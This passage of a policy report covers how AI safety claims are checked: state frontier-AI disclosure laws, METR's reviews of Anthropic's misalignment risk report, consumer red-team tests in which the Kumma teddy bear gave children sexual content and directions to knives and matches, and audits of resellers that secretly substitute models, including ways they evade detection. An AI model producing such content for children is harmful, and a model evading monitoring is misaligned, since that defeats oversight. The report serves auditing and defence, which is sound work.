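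A buyer could also have run a small test, perhaps in an afternoon. If a marketing firm submitted 50 texts that it knew an AI wrote, a detector that catches 98% of AI-written texts would flag about 49 of them, while one that catches 53% would flag about 27. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

IntelliVision's trade customers could have checked its claim even more easily, by looking up the company on NIST's website. A manufacturer that puts face recognition in thousands of front-door systems has good reason to do so. Of the three cases, only this one had a free, independent test already available, yet the claim lasted more than five years.

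The hospitals would have needed more patience to test Pieces's claim. A hospital could not have confirmed a rate of 1 severe error in 100,000 summaries on its own, but it could have refuted one. If that rate were right, a check of 3,000 summaries would have only a 3% chance of finding any severe errors, so finding one would be good evidence against the claim. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the same check would find at least one 95% of the time. Before starting, the hospital would have had to ask what Pieces counted as severe and who did the counting. Pieces said that it guaranteed its low hallucination rate by contract, but the guarantee would pay out only if somebody found the errors.

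### Safety statements by frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, make claims that no customer can test this way. A hospital can read 3,000 summaries to check their accuracy, but it can't use a sample to check that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Legislators in three states have responded with rules about what developers must publish and whether they may mislead people about it.

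California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they will prevent catastrophic risks. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about a company's compliance with its own framework. The word "materially" excludes minor errors, such as a wrong date on a web page.

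The legislature softened the ban before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, it exempted statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption makes the ban narrower than the FTC's rule. The FTC did not have to show that Workado knew its figure was wrong, while a developer in California may escape liability if it reasonably believed a statement that turned out to be false. Some leeway is reasonable because nobody can measure catastrophic risk precisely, but it also favours companies that test less carefully, unless courts treat careless testing as unreasonable.

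The first public accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own commitments. OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and its framework requires special safeguards for such models. No public enforcement action appears to have followed.

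The Midas Project did not need access to the model, because the accusation compares OpenAI's published framework with its published classification. This comparison was possible only because companies now have to put their promises in writing. The group could not see which safeguards OpenAI had running internally. California's attorney general can demand that kind of evidence, and Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Until they start work, the state will depend heavily on outsiders who read long documents closely.

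Ordinary deception law applies to frontier developers too. In 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at risk. The complaint relies partly on the state's deceptive practices law. PPC Land reports that it cites OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission, along with advertisements telling parents that ChatGPT has "always-on teen safety protections". The advertising claim looks much easier to test in court because the state can show if the protections were off for some teenagers, whereas a poor safety record would not by itself prove that safety wasn't part of the company's mission.

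New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a similar ban on misleading statements. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that size. A fine that small won't deter many companies, but a public finding that a developer misled people about catastrophic risk might.

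Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a developer's records could check what the Midas Project could not. The Delve allegations show how much the usefulness of an audit depends on its details, especially who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone who might object sees the auditor's working papers.

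### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviews of developers' safety claims are sometimes done voluntarily. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published in February. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, and it gave METR non-public material for the review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR then issued an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another if the published changes differed in ways that mattered.

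A second review, on 20 October, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

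A claim can be probably true and still badly supported, and METR could judge the two separately because it had seen more evidence than the public. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that outside readers could not have reached from the published version.

METR could not measure the risk because no test gives the rate of an event that has never happened, so its reviewers had to judge whether Anthropic's argument was sound and its evidence good enough. They depended on Anthropic for much of that evidence and had no power to stop the company from repeating a claim they found weak. The public has to trust METR's account of the withheld examples.

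METR's reason for agreeing, that the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough damage, also becomes weaker with each more capable model. A developer that repeats the July conclusion for a later model would be making a claim inherited from earlier ones. METR published its review about three months after the date the claim describes. An annual audit like the one Illinois will require could easily be completed after the developer has replaced the model it covers.

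## An AI teddy bear withdrawn and returned to sale

A toy company can replace the AI model behind a product a family already owns without the family noticing. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy, shows how hard this makes it to check a safety claim. In November 2025 a consumer group published conversations in which the bear discussed sex in explicit detail and said where to find kitchen knives. The supplier of its AI model cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy stopped selling its toys and announced a safety audit. It resumed selling the bear less than two weeks after the report.

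### What the testers found

Kumma has a battery, microphone, speaker and wireless hotspot zipped inside it. It sends a child's words over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but owners could choose others on a web page. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models directly, but it lets other companies build products on them under policies that require those companies to keep minors safe.

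*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which the researchers ran for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They bought four AI toys but could fully test only three because the fourth kept losing its internet connection. They asked each toy about dangerous household objects, drugs, violence and sex, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

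In the short conversations, the toys mostly avoided questions about drugs, violence and sex or referred the user to an adult, though Kumma tended to give some information first. On its default setting, Kumma also told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In the long conversations, its safeguards failed badly, and it introduced explicit sexual topics that the researchers had not raised.

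Long conversations are a known weakness of language models, and OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange goes on. One of the other toys, a small robot called Miko 3, largely avoided the problem because it kept almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it safer but dull as a companion.

The researchers were adults, and in the worst conversation they kept pressing the subject. They accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. Kumma's answers also varied between conversations, so the tests can't show how often a child would hear something harmful. But all the bears on the same setting rely on the same online service, so a serious failure in one is a reason to worry about the rest.

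OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the bear's instructions for lighting a match to GPT-4o. But the bear was running a model from Mistral, a French developer, when it gave Murray and colleagues the step-by-step instructions they quote. Cutting off OpenAI's models would not have prevented that answer.

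### Eleven days in November

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. In a statement dated 14 November, cited in CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), PIRG said OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. MPR News' *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), published on 20 November, puts the suspension "earlier this week", which would be Monday the 17th at the earliest. PIRG may have added to its statement after the 14th, so the exact day is uncertain.

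FoloToy paused sales at about the same time. According to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*, it first mentioned only "the affected product". It later told PIRG that it had suspended sales of all its products.

Futurism reported that FoloToy announced the restart on a Monday, which must have been 24 November because CNN was still reporting the suspension on the 19th. By Thursday the 27th, a reporter could buy the bear on FoloToy's website at the old price, according to an AFP story in Malay Mail (2025).

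It was much less clear which model the bear now used. Gizmodo found that FoloToy's website still described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o". Futurism found two versions of GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, among the choices on the web page for the toy's owners. AFP, also citing FoloToy's website, reported that Kumma now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. These accounts may all be partly right, since the toy offered a choice of models and websites often go out of date. Futurism and Gizmodo both inferred that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. A menu entry is decent evidence of that, but it doesn't prove that the toy's answers came from the listed model.

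### What the audit claim told a buyer

Before the scandal, FoloToy had claimed very little about safety. Murray and colleagues note that, unlike some competitors, it did not advertise robust safeguards on its website, and it gave no age range for the bear. It made its most prominent safety claim when it put the bear back on sale.

In its announcement, FoloToy said it had started "a deep, company-wide internal safety audit", strengthened its content moderation and deployed new safety rules through its cloud system. It said it was restoring sales after "rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement" of its safety modules. FoloToy's account of the audit was unsupported, because the announcement did not identify the people who did the work, the tests they ran, the pass mark or the model they tested. It also did not mention data protection, which the company had promised the audit would cover.

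The speed alone doesn't prove that the audit was superficial. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of hour-long conversations would go wrong, FoloToy would have needed 299 such conversations without a failure, by the detection formula given earlier. Five people talking to bears for eight hours a day could finish in about seven and a half days, and software that sent text straight to the model would be much faster. But if owners can choose among four models, the company needs a set of conversations for each, and it has to start again whenever it changes the model or the filter.

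A buyer could have asked FoloToy for the name and version of each model tested, the number and length of the test conversations, and the share that failed. The most useful question would have been what changes would lead the company to test again, because the answer would still help months later, when the test results might be out of date.

The pause in sales did nothing about the Kummas that families already owned. OpenAI's suspension should have stopped those bears from using its models, but an owner could presumably have switched to another company's. FoloToy's cloud changes could reach all the bears without a recall, which would not be possible with a faulty charger, but a bad change would reach them just as quickly.

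### Why a toy laboratory would miss the fault

Ordinary toy checks test for hazards in the object itself. In the first half of 2025, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 498 violation notices for toy shipments. Murray and colleagues' list of violations includes 65 shipments with too much lead and 48 with too many phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. A laboratory could have correctly passed Kumma's fabric, seams and battery without finding out what the bear would say.

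The fault lay in the model, the instructions it received and the filter on its answers, all of which FoloToy could change remotely. An inspector who tested the conversation could easily stop too soon. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards fail on 1 in 1,000 answers at the start of a chat and on 1 in 50 after ten minutes. An inspector who asks 20 opening questions has a 2% chance of seeing a failure, while one who keeps talking and hears 40 answers after that point has a 55% chance.

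Even a good test goes out of date when the company changes the toy's software. If the software changes every month and an authority tests the toy once a year, eleven of the twelve versions reach children without an official test. If the company changes the model between the test and the laboratory's report, the authority may be unable to reproduce its own finding. Inspectors would need to save full recordings with the date, the settings and whatever the company discloses about the model. Buying the toy and registering it under a cover identity would also help, because a company that recognises an inspector's account could apply stricter filters to it.

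Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, argues that a company should pay for a fresh safety evaluation before it switches AI providers, adds conversational abilities or alters its filters. Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's online safety, compares such changes to a toy maker changing the material of a stuffed animal, which most people would expect somebody to check. The comparison is good, but a strict version of the rule would have delayed FoloToy's repairs. It would make more sense to let companies tighten a filter at once and require an independent test before they adopt a new model or loosen the rules.

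### What EU law requires of a talking toy

Under the Toy Safety Directive of 2009, which still governs toys sold in the EU, a toy must not endanger children's safety or health when they use it in a foreseeable way. The manufacturer must analyse its chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards. If the manufacturer follows European standards that cover all the relevant requirements, it can declare the toy compliant itself; otherwise, a notified body must examine the type. Those standards cover matters such as small parts and burning fabric, but none covers conversation, so one could argue that a chatbot toy needs a notified body. A manufacturer would probably reply that speech isn't on the list of hazards.

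Other laws fill part of the gap. Since August 2025, EU rules on radio equipment have required internet-connected toys to protect children's personal data, which matters for a bear with a microphone but doesn't affect what it says. The General Product Safety Regulation covers risks that more specific laws leave out, and it lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the things to consider. An authority could probably have used it against a bear like Kumma. Directions to knives and matches would be the easier case because they could lead to physical injury.

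The new Toy Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, applies from 1 August 2030. Its safety requirement explicitly includes children's psychological and mental health, and manufacturers of connected toys must assess risks to it where relevant. Toys will also need a digital product passport. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for some AI in toys, on its own timetable.

Neither toy law settles how often a manufacturer must repeat the assessment. The Commission's three-part test for altered goods, described earlier, offers one answer. If a company moves its bears to a model with weaker safeguards that the original assessment did not foresee, and goes on selling them, there is a good argument that it is supplying a new product and needs a new declaration. Inspectors would first have to find out that the model had changed. A product passport or a Safety Gate alert would help if it recorded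 the current model and the date of the last change. With only a photograph and a batch number, an inspector in another country could test the same bear a month later and find nothing wrong.

Age labels are another weak point, because EU toy law covers products meant for play by children under 14. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media and technology for families, found AI toys labelled 13+ whose advertising featured children aged 3 to 8. An authority can judge a toy by how it is designed and sold rather than by its label, but only if it notices the mismatch.

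### Who could stop the sale

News coverage of the case mentions no order from a public authority. PIRG bought a bear and talked to it, OpenAI withdrew its model, and FoloToy then decided to stop selling. In the United States, almost all recalls are voluntary, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission cannot automatically order one.

A model supplier can act much faster than a regulator because it needs only its own terms of service. OpenAI had information that PIRG lacked and told the group that it monitors its services for violations, yet it suspended FoloToy only after outsiders had done the testing. If OpenAI did restore access within days, it seems to have published neither its reasons nor its conditions, whereas an EU authority that withdraws a product has to state its grounds. A toy company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no supplier that can cut it off.

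PIRG tested Kumma again for its November 2026 report. This time the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The retest is much better evidence than the audit announcement, although it covers only the version PIRG tested. Pendley notes that it had become less clear which model generated the bear's conversation.

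The same tests included a plastic bunny that Alilo sells for children as young as three. After PIRG found in 2025 that the bunny gave sexually explicit answers, the company said it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". In 2026 the bunny gave explicit answers again. FoloToy and Alilo had made similar promises, and a parent reading them in December 2025 could not have told from those promises alone which toy would improve.

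Retailers acted more quickly in 2026. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys that PIRG had flagged (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). On 23 November more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. The coalition had counted more than 50 on Amazon's US site, many promoted for children as young as three but with age settings of 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it required third-party sellers to follow the law, but the law barely covers what a toy says. Ten days later it was removing many AI toys and introducing stricter checks (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*). California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January (toynews-online.biz, 2026, *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?*).

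Marketplaces also have records of who bought each toy, and Pendley wants them to use those records to warn families directly, which neither PIRG nor OpenAI could do. Direct warnings would matter most for a toy like the one in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026). The BBC asked a plush toy for three-year-olds a question about sex and got a reply meant for somebody at risk of self-harm. Nobody could find out who made the toy, so there was no company to ask for an audit.

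## Resellers that serve a different model from the one they name

Reporters could not determine which model the Kumma bear used once it was back on sale. A company that buys AI through a reseller can be equally unsure which model its own product uses. Its software requests GPT-5 from the reseller's API and receives an answer labelled GPT-5, but the reseller wrote the label. The reseller may have passed the request to OpenAI or to a much cheaper model, and one answer rarely shows which.

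A reseller can save a lot by serving a cheaper model than the one it names. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) for GPT-6 Sol and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna, according to the price list in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* by Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026). A reseller that fills orders for Sol with Luna cuts its cost for output tokens by 95%.

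### How researchers found 17 shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) was the first systematic audit of such sellers. It examined "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models through their own accounts, get around the developers' regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests. Customers use them because the official service is expensive or unavailable to them. OpenAI, for instance, does not serve China, Russia or Iran. Companies that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter, don't count as shadow APIs.

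The researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that used a language model API, 21 called a shadow one. The researchers then searched code on GitHub for the web addresses of those shadow APIs. This led to more papers and services, and they repeated the search until they found nothing new. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had shut down before the researchers finished writing. Many of the customers who trusted a model's name were therefore AI researchers, who then published results about that model.

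Zhang and colleagues audited three of the services, which they call A, E and H. They chose these three because they were popular, open to the public and sold a wide range of models. At each one they tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one company). Between September and December 2025 they sent the same questions to these endpoints and to the developers' own APIs.

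### What the audit found

The largest gap in accuracy was 47.21 percentage points. It occurred on questions from a medical licensing exam, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. On legal questions, the model scored 40 to 43 points lower through the shadow APIs. The gaps were much smaller on science and mathematics questions, where service E averaged 2.6 points below the official APIs and service A averaged 9.8 points below.

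All three versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test described below, so the 47-point gap isn't evidence that anyone swapped the model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its "thinking" switched off or cut short. Thinking is the reasoning a model does before it answers, and it costs money. Customers would then have received the right model in a much weaker state. The problem is common enough that *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a separate audit for it.

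To test safety, the researchers sent three of the models 150 harmful requests, disguised with four known tricks for getting past safeguards. Another model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked safer through the resellers. When the researchers reversed the letters in the requests, the official version scored 0.90 on one set of requests and the resold versions about 0.67. This may be because a model that thinks less is worse at reading backwards, rather than because its safeguards are better.

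GPT-5 mini showed the opposite pattern under a different trick, with a harmfulness score of 0.05 through service A and 0.01 through OpenAI. The first score is five times as high, but on 50 requests the difference amounts to about two fully harmful answers. The study is stronger evidence that safety results don't carry over between services than that resold models are more dangerous. A safety researcher who tests a model through a reseller could make the official model look better or worse than it is, and an app maker who uses a reseller but relies on the official results has safeguards that nobody measured.

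The researchers checked the models' identities with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that asks a model a set of carefully chosen questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models' answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a different model from the one on sale. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model, but only loosely.

| Model on sale | Service | Closest match | Compared with the model on sale |
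|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4-9B | Much smaller |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | Small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B | Much smaller |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat | Same family, without the reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek V3, March version | Another version |
| GPT-4o mini | A | GPT-4o | Larger |
| GPT-5 mini | H | GPT-5 | Larger |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A, E | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Newer |

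In six of the 11 mismatches, the reseller appears to have supplied a cheaper model under the name of a better one. Four seem to be larger or newer models than the ones named, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply, although service A charged about seven times Google's price for its Gemini 2.0 Flash. Careless routing or errors by the fingerprinting tool could explain some of these mismatches.

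On endpoints the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false flag on average, so chance can't explain 11. The tool's guess about which model was answering is less reliable. It matched the GPT-5 endpoints at services A and E to GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, yet both scored within 8 points of the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved only 3% of the same problems when the researchers ran it, so it's hard to believe that a model this small was keeping up with GPT-5. It seems at least as likely that the endpoints served GPT-5 with hidden instructions that changed its style. A separate statistical test also found that the answers from both endpoints differed from OpenAI's, so something had changed.

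The researchers tested three of the 17 services, which is too few to estimate how common substitution is. They picked popular ones, ran the tests over a few months and could not see which model was running. A reseller can also change its supplier overnight.

### Newer audits

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of 20 resellers offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The tests used questions that the official models usually get right and cheaper ones often get wrong. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed suspiciously from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but unproven. Zhang and colleagues had found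 no link, but they tested only 24 endpoints from three sellers and could easily have missed one.

The worst reseller answered 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of the 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag, so passing one test is weak evidence that a reseller will pass a month later.

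Some resellers changed things other than the model. Four returned tool calls, which are instructions for other software to act, although the request had explicitly forbidden them, but none did so in the second round. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests, and account records showed that at least one charged for the excess. Hidden instructions added to each request could explain the extra tokens and would also affect the model's behavior, but Wu and colleagues could not see what the resellers forwarded.

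*KBF* (2026), short for "knowledge boundary as fingerprint", describes another test based on what a model does and doesn't know. The test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. The audits used different methods on different sellers, so their rates can't be combined.

### Why a model's name works like a mark

A model's name suggests that its developer's test results apply to it, much as a notified body's number on a mask suggests that the body has checked the mask. A buyer who sees "GPT-5" can look up how OpenAI tested GPT-5 and how often it refused dangerous requests. If a reseller puts that name on another model, those results appear to cover a model that never went through those tests. The reseller makes a false claim only about the model's identity, and the buyer infers the safety claims from it. Of the AI cases in this report, this is the closest to a counterfeit mark, and it doesn't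 require forging a document.

The check that exposed forged mask certificates works less well for resellers. BSI could confirm that it had never issued a certificate, and OpenAI could likewise confirm that it had not authorised a reseller, because its terms forbid customers to resell their access. But an unauthorised reseller may still pass on real answers from GPT-5, so somebody has to test the answers to find out which model produced them.

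Zhang and colleagues found several resellers that displayed "model verification passed" badges on their price pages to reassure worried buyers. Such a badge is an unsupported claim unless the reseller states who ran the test and when, and even a genuine test would cover only the model being served that day.

### Hosts that run the right model differently

By contrast, companies that host open-weight models usually have the developer's permission to run the model and use its name. They can cut costs by quantizing it, and they can also damage it unintentionally.

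vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a blog post by a user of the open-source program vLLM, which many hosts use to run models, describes such an accident. The user ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the correct weights. On Moonshot's own test of 4,000 requests, the official service had made 1,286 valid tool calls. The copy on vLLM made 218.

The main cause was an error in the template that turns a conversation into text for the model. vLLM left out a setting that marks where the assistant's reply should begin, so the model tended to continue the conversation instead of answering it. The number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 after the user and Moonshot fixed this and a second template error. Nobody had swapped or altered the weights, so a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file would have matched before and after the fixes.

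Even after the repairs, about a quarter of the tool calls were invalid. Moonshot's own service includes an "Enforcer" that prevents the model from calling tools the customer hasn't offered. The Enforcer is separate from the weights, so a host can run the published weights unchanged and still deliver a less reliable product than the one Moonshot tested.

A reseller that sells Qwen as GPT-4o mini lies about the name. A host that quantizes Kimi K2 without disclosing it uses the right name, but the model's test results may no longer apply. A host with a broken template causes the same problem by mistake. The customer gets an untested product in all three cases, but the differences between them affect blame and the remedy, since an honest host will want to fix the fault.

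### How Model Equality Testing works

Customers can detect many of these changes without the host's help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detection as a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

The auditor begins with a set of prompts, such as 25 Wikipedia passages for the model to continue. A model's output is partly random, so the auditor collects ten answers to each prompt from the host, 250 in all, and another 250 from a reference copy. For an open-weight model, the reference copy is the published weights, run on a trusted computer with the same settings.

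The next step is to measure how far apart the two sets are. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where they have the same character or token. It then averages this count over pairs of reference answers (R), pairs of host answers (H) and mixed pairs with one of each (M). The distance between the sets is

R + H - 2M

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose instead that two reference answers agree at 8 positions on average, two host answers agree at 14, and a mixed pair agrees at 8. The distance is then 8 + 14 - 2 × 8 = 6, because the host's answers resemble each other more than they resemble the reference answers.

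Finally, the auditor must decide how large a distance is suspicious, since two batches from the same model also differ by chance. One method is to mix all 500 answers, deal them at random into two piles of 250 and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor flags the host only if the real distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones. A stricter rate protects honest hosts but lets more altered models pass. In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of catching changes such as quantization. It was much worse at detecting a model stored at 16 bits per weight instead of 32, which is a very mild change.

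In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that nine companies used to serve Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and 16-bit versions, and at least half of ten repeated tests agreed. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no company saw the results before publication.

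A failed test doesn't show why a reseller's model differs from the original. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. But in the sample answers printed in the paper, Perplexity's version kept giving the same publisher and year for a book, while the original's answers varied. It looks more like Perplexity had turned down the randomness than swapped the model. These results are more than two years old and don't show how the same companies run their models today.

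Testing has since become cheaper. Gao and colleagues paid less than $1 per audit, and Miao and colleagues need at most 5 cents. Miao and colleagues ask an endpoint to choose from a short list, such as letters or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. With five such questions, asked 50 times each, they could tell apart all 16 models they tried. They need 5,000 answers from the official model for comparison, but can reuse these in every later audit. However, a small change in settings or instructions can trigger a flag even when the model is the right one.

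### What a determined cheat can do

These tests work best on resellers that aren't trying to beat them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines what a dishonest seller might do. Asking the model which model it is proves little, because a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" usually changes its answer. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling quantized models from the originals.

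A reseller can also send only some requests to a substitute model. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, their test always detected a reseller that used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 for a quarter of its Astra requests. When the substitute was GPT-6 Luna, from the same family as Astra, the test detected it only 4% of the time if Luna answered a quarter of the requests, and 78% of the time if it answered half. These detection rates are probably too high, because the researchers chose their questions partly by how badly these same substitutes did on them.

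A reseller's most effective way to evade an audit is to detect the test requests, which can stand out because ordinary customers rarely ask for a random colour 50 times in a row. Suppose a reseller detects 95% of test requests and sends them to the real model, while all other requests go to a cheaper one. Of 250 test requests, about 12 would be answered by the cheaper model, so the reseller would appear to cheat 5% of the time instead of nearly always. Auditors can make detection harder by using ordinary-looking questions and accounts.

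*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research showing that sellers can train a cheap model to imitate an expensive one's fingerprint. In the first version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues saw promise in log probabilities, the numbers some APIs provide to show how likely the model thought each token was. The later conference version concludes that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". Log probabilities fail too, because the same model produces slightly different numbers from one run to the next.

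That conclusion applies to sellers who try to hide the substitution. Output tests have already flagged many who apparently didn't try. A failed test is still a good reason to stop buying, but a pass is weak evidence that the named model is being served when the seller has the motive and skill to cheat.

### Hardware attestation

Cai and colleagues propose checking the machine instead of the answers. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't inspect or alter. When the host loads a model there, a process called attestation begins, in which the chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software and weights and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the developer published. If both checks pass and the customer's connection ends inside the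 sealed area, the host can't secretly send the request to a cheaper model.

Attestation proves that a particular file is running, not that the file is safe or that its model card is accurate. It would also have missed the vLLM fault unless the customer had a fingerprint of correctly configured software to compare against. And the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

The conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes the slowdown as modest. Even a modest slowdown matters to hosts that compete on price. If a server handled 10% fewer requests, a host would need about 11% more servers to serve the same number of customers. The main alternative, a mathematical proof that the computation was done correctly, takes far more computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a model with 68 million weights, and current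 language models have thousands of times as many.

The bigger obstacle is that attestation requires the host's cooperation. Shadow API operators have no reason to volunteer, and they couldn't attest that they were serving GPT-5 anyway because they don't have its weights. OpenAI would have to sign its own answers so that resellers could pass the signature on. Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler option, in which the developer runs a service for checking a model's identity. Developers that forbid resale may be reluctant to build such a tool for the customers of unauthorised resellers, though it would also protect their own reputations. Attestation has better prospects for open-weight models, because hosts can use it to win customers from competitors that don't offer it.

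### Moonshot checks the companies that host its models

After customers complained that Kimi K2 handled tool calls badly, Moonshot AI found large differences between the companies hosting the model. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* now sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's official API. It measures whether the hosted model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format, and Moonshot publishes each host's results by name.

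In November 2025, two of the 12 companies hosting one version of the model scored below Moonshot's threshold of 80% for calling tools at the right moments: Groq scored 70% and Nebius 51%. The threshold can't be 100%, because repeated runs of the official API agreed only 84% of the time on average. Groq formatted every call correctly, but four hosts that passed the threshold, including Together and Baseten, did so for only about 72% of calls, so a customer who checked only one measure could easily pick the wrong host.

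For a later model, K2.6, Moonshot replaced this with a broader set of six checks, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. They include a long mathematics test, because short tests can miss damage from quantization. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. The company promised a public leaderboard and early access to new models, so that hosts can find faults before customers do. It traced many of the earlier complaints to wrong settings rather than altered weights.

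Moonshot checks the companies that host its model much as a brand owner hunts counterfeits. A brand owner knows the genuine product better than any inspector, makes test purchases and has a commercial reason to keep going, but it can also ask customs to seize fakes and sue the people who sell them. Moonshot gave its weights away, and the hosts it checks are mostly legitimate businesses, so it relies on publicity and on helping them fix their software. That worked well with vLLM, where both sides wanted the same result.

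Moonshot also competes with the companies it grades, because it sells access to Kimi itself, and its official API is the standard they have to match. Moonshot has published its test code and half of its test requests, so a host that doubts its score can repeat much of the testing. However, none of the six checks covers safety, so a host could top the leaderboard with a copy of Kimi that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

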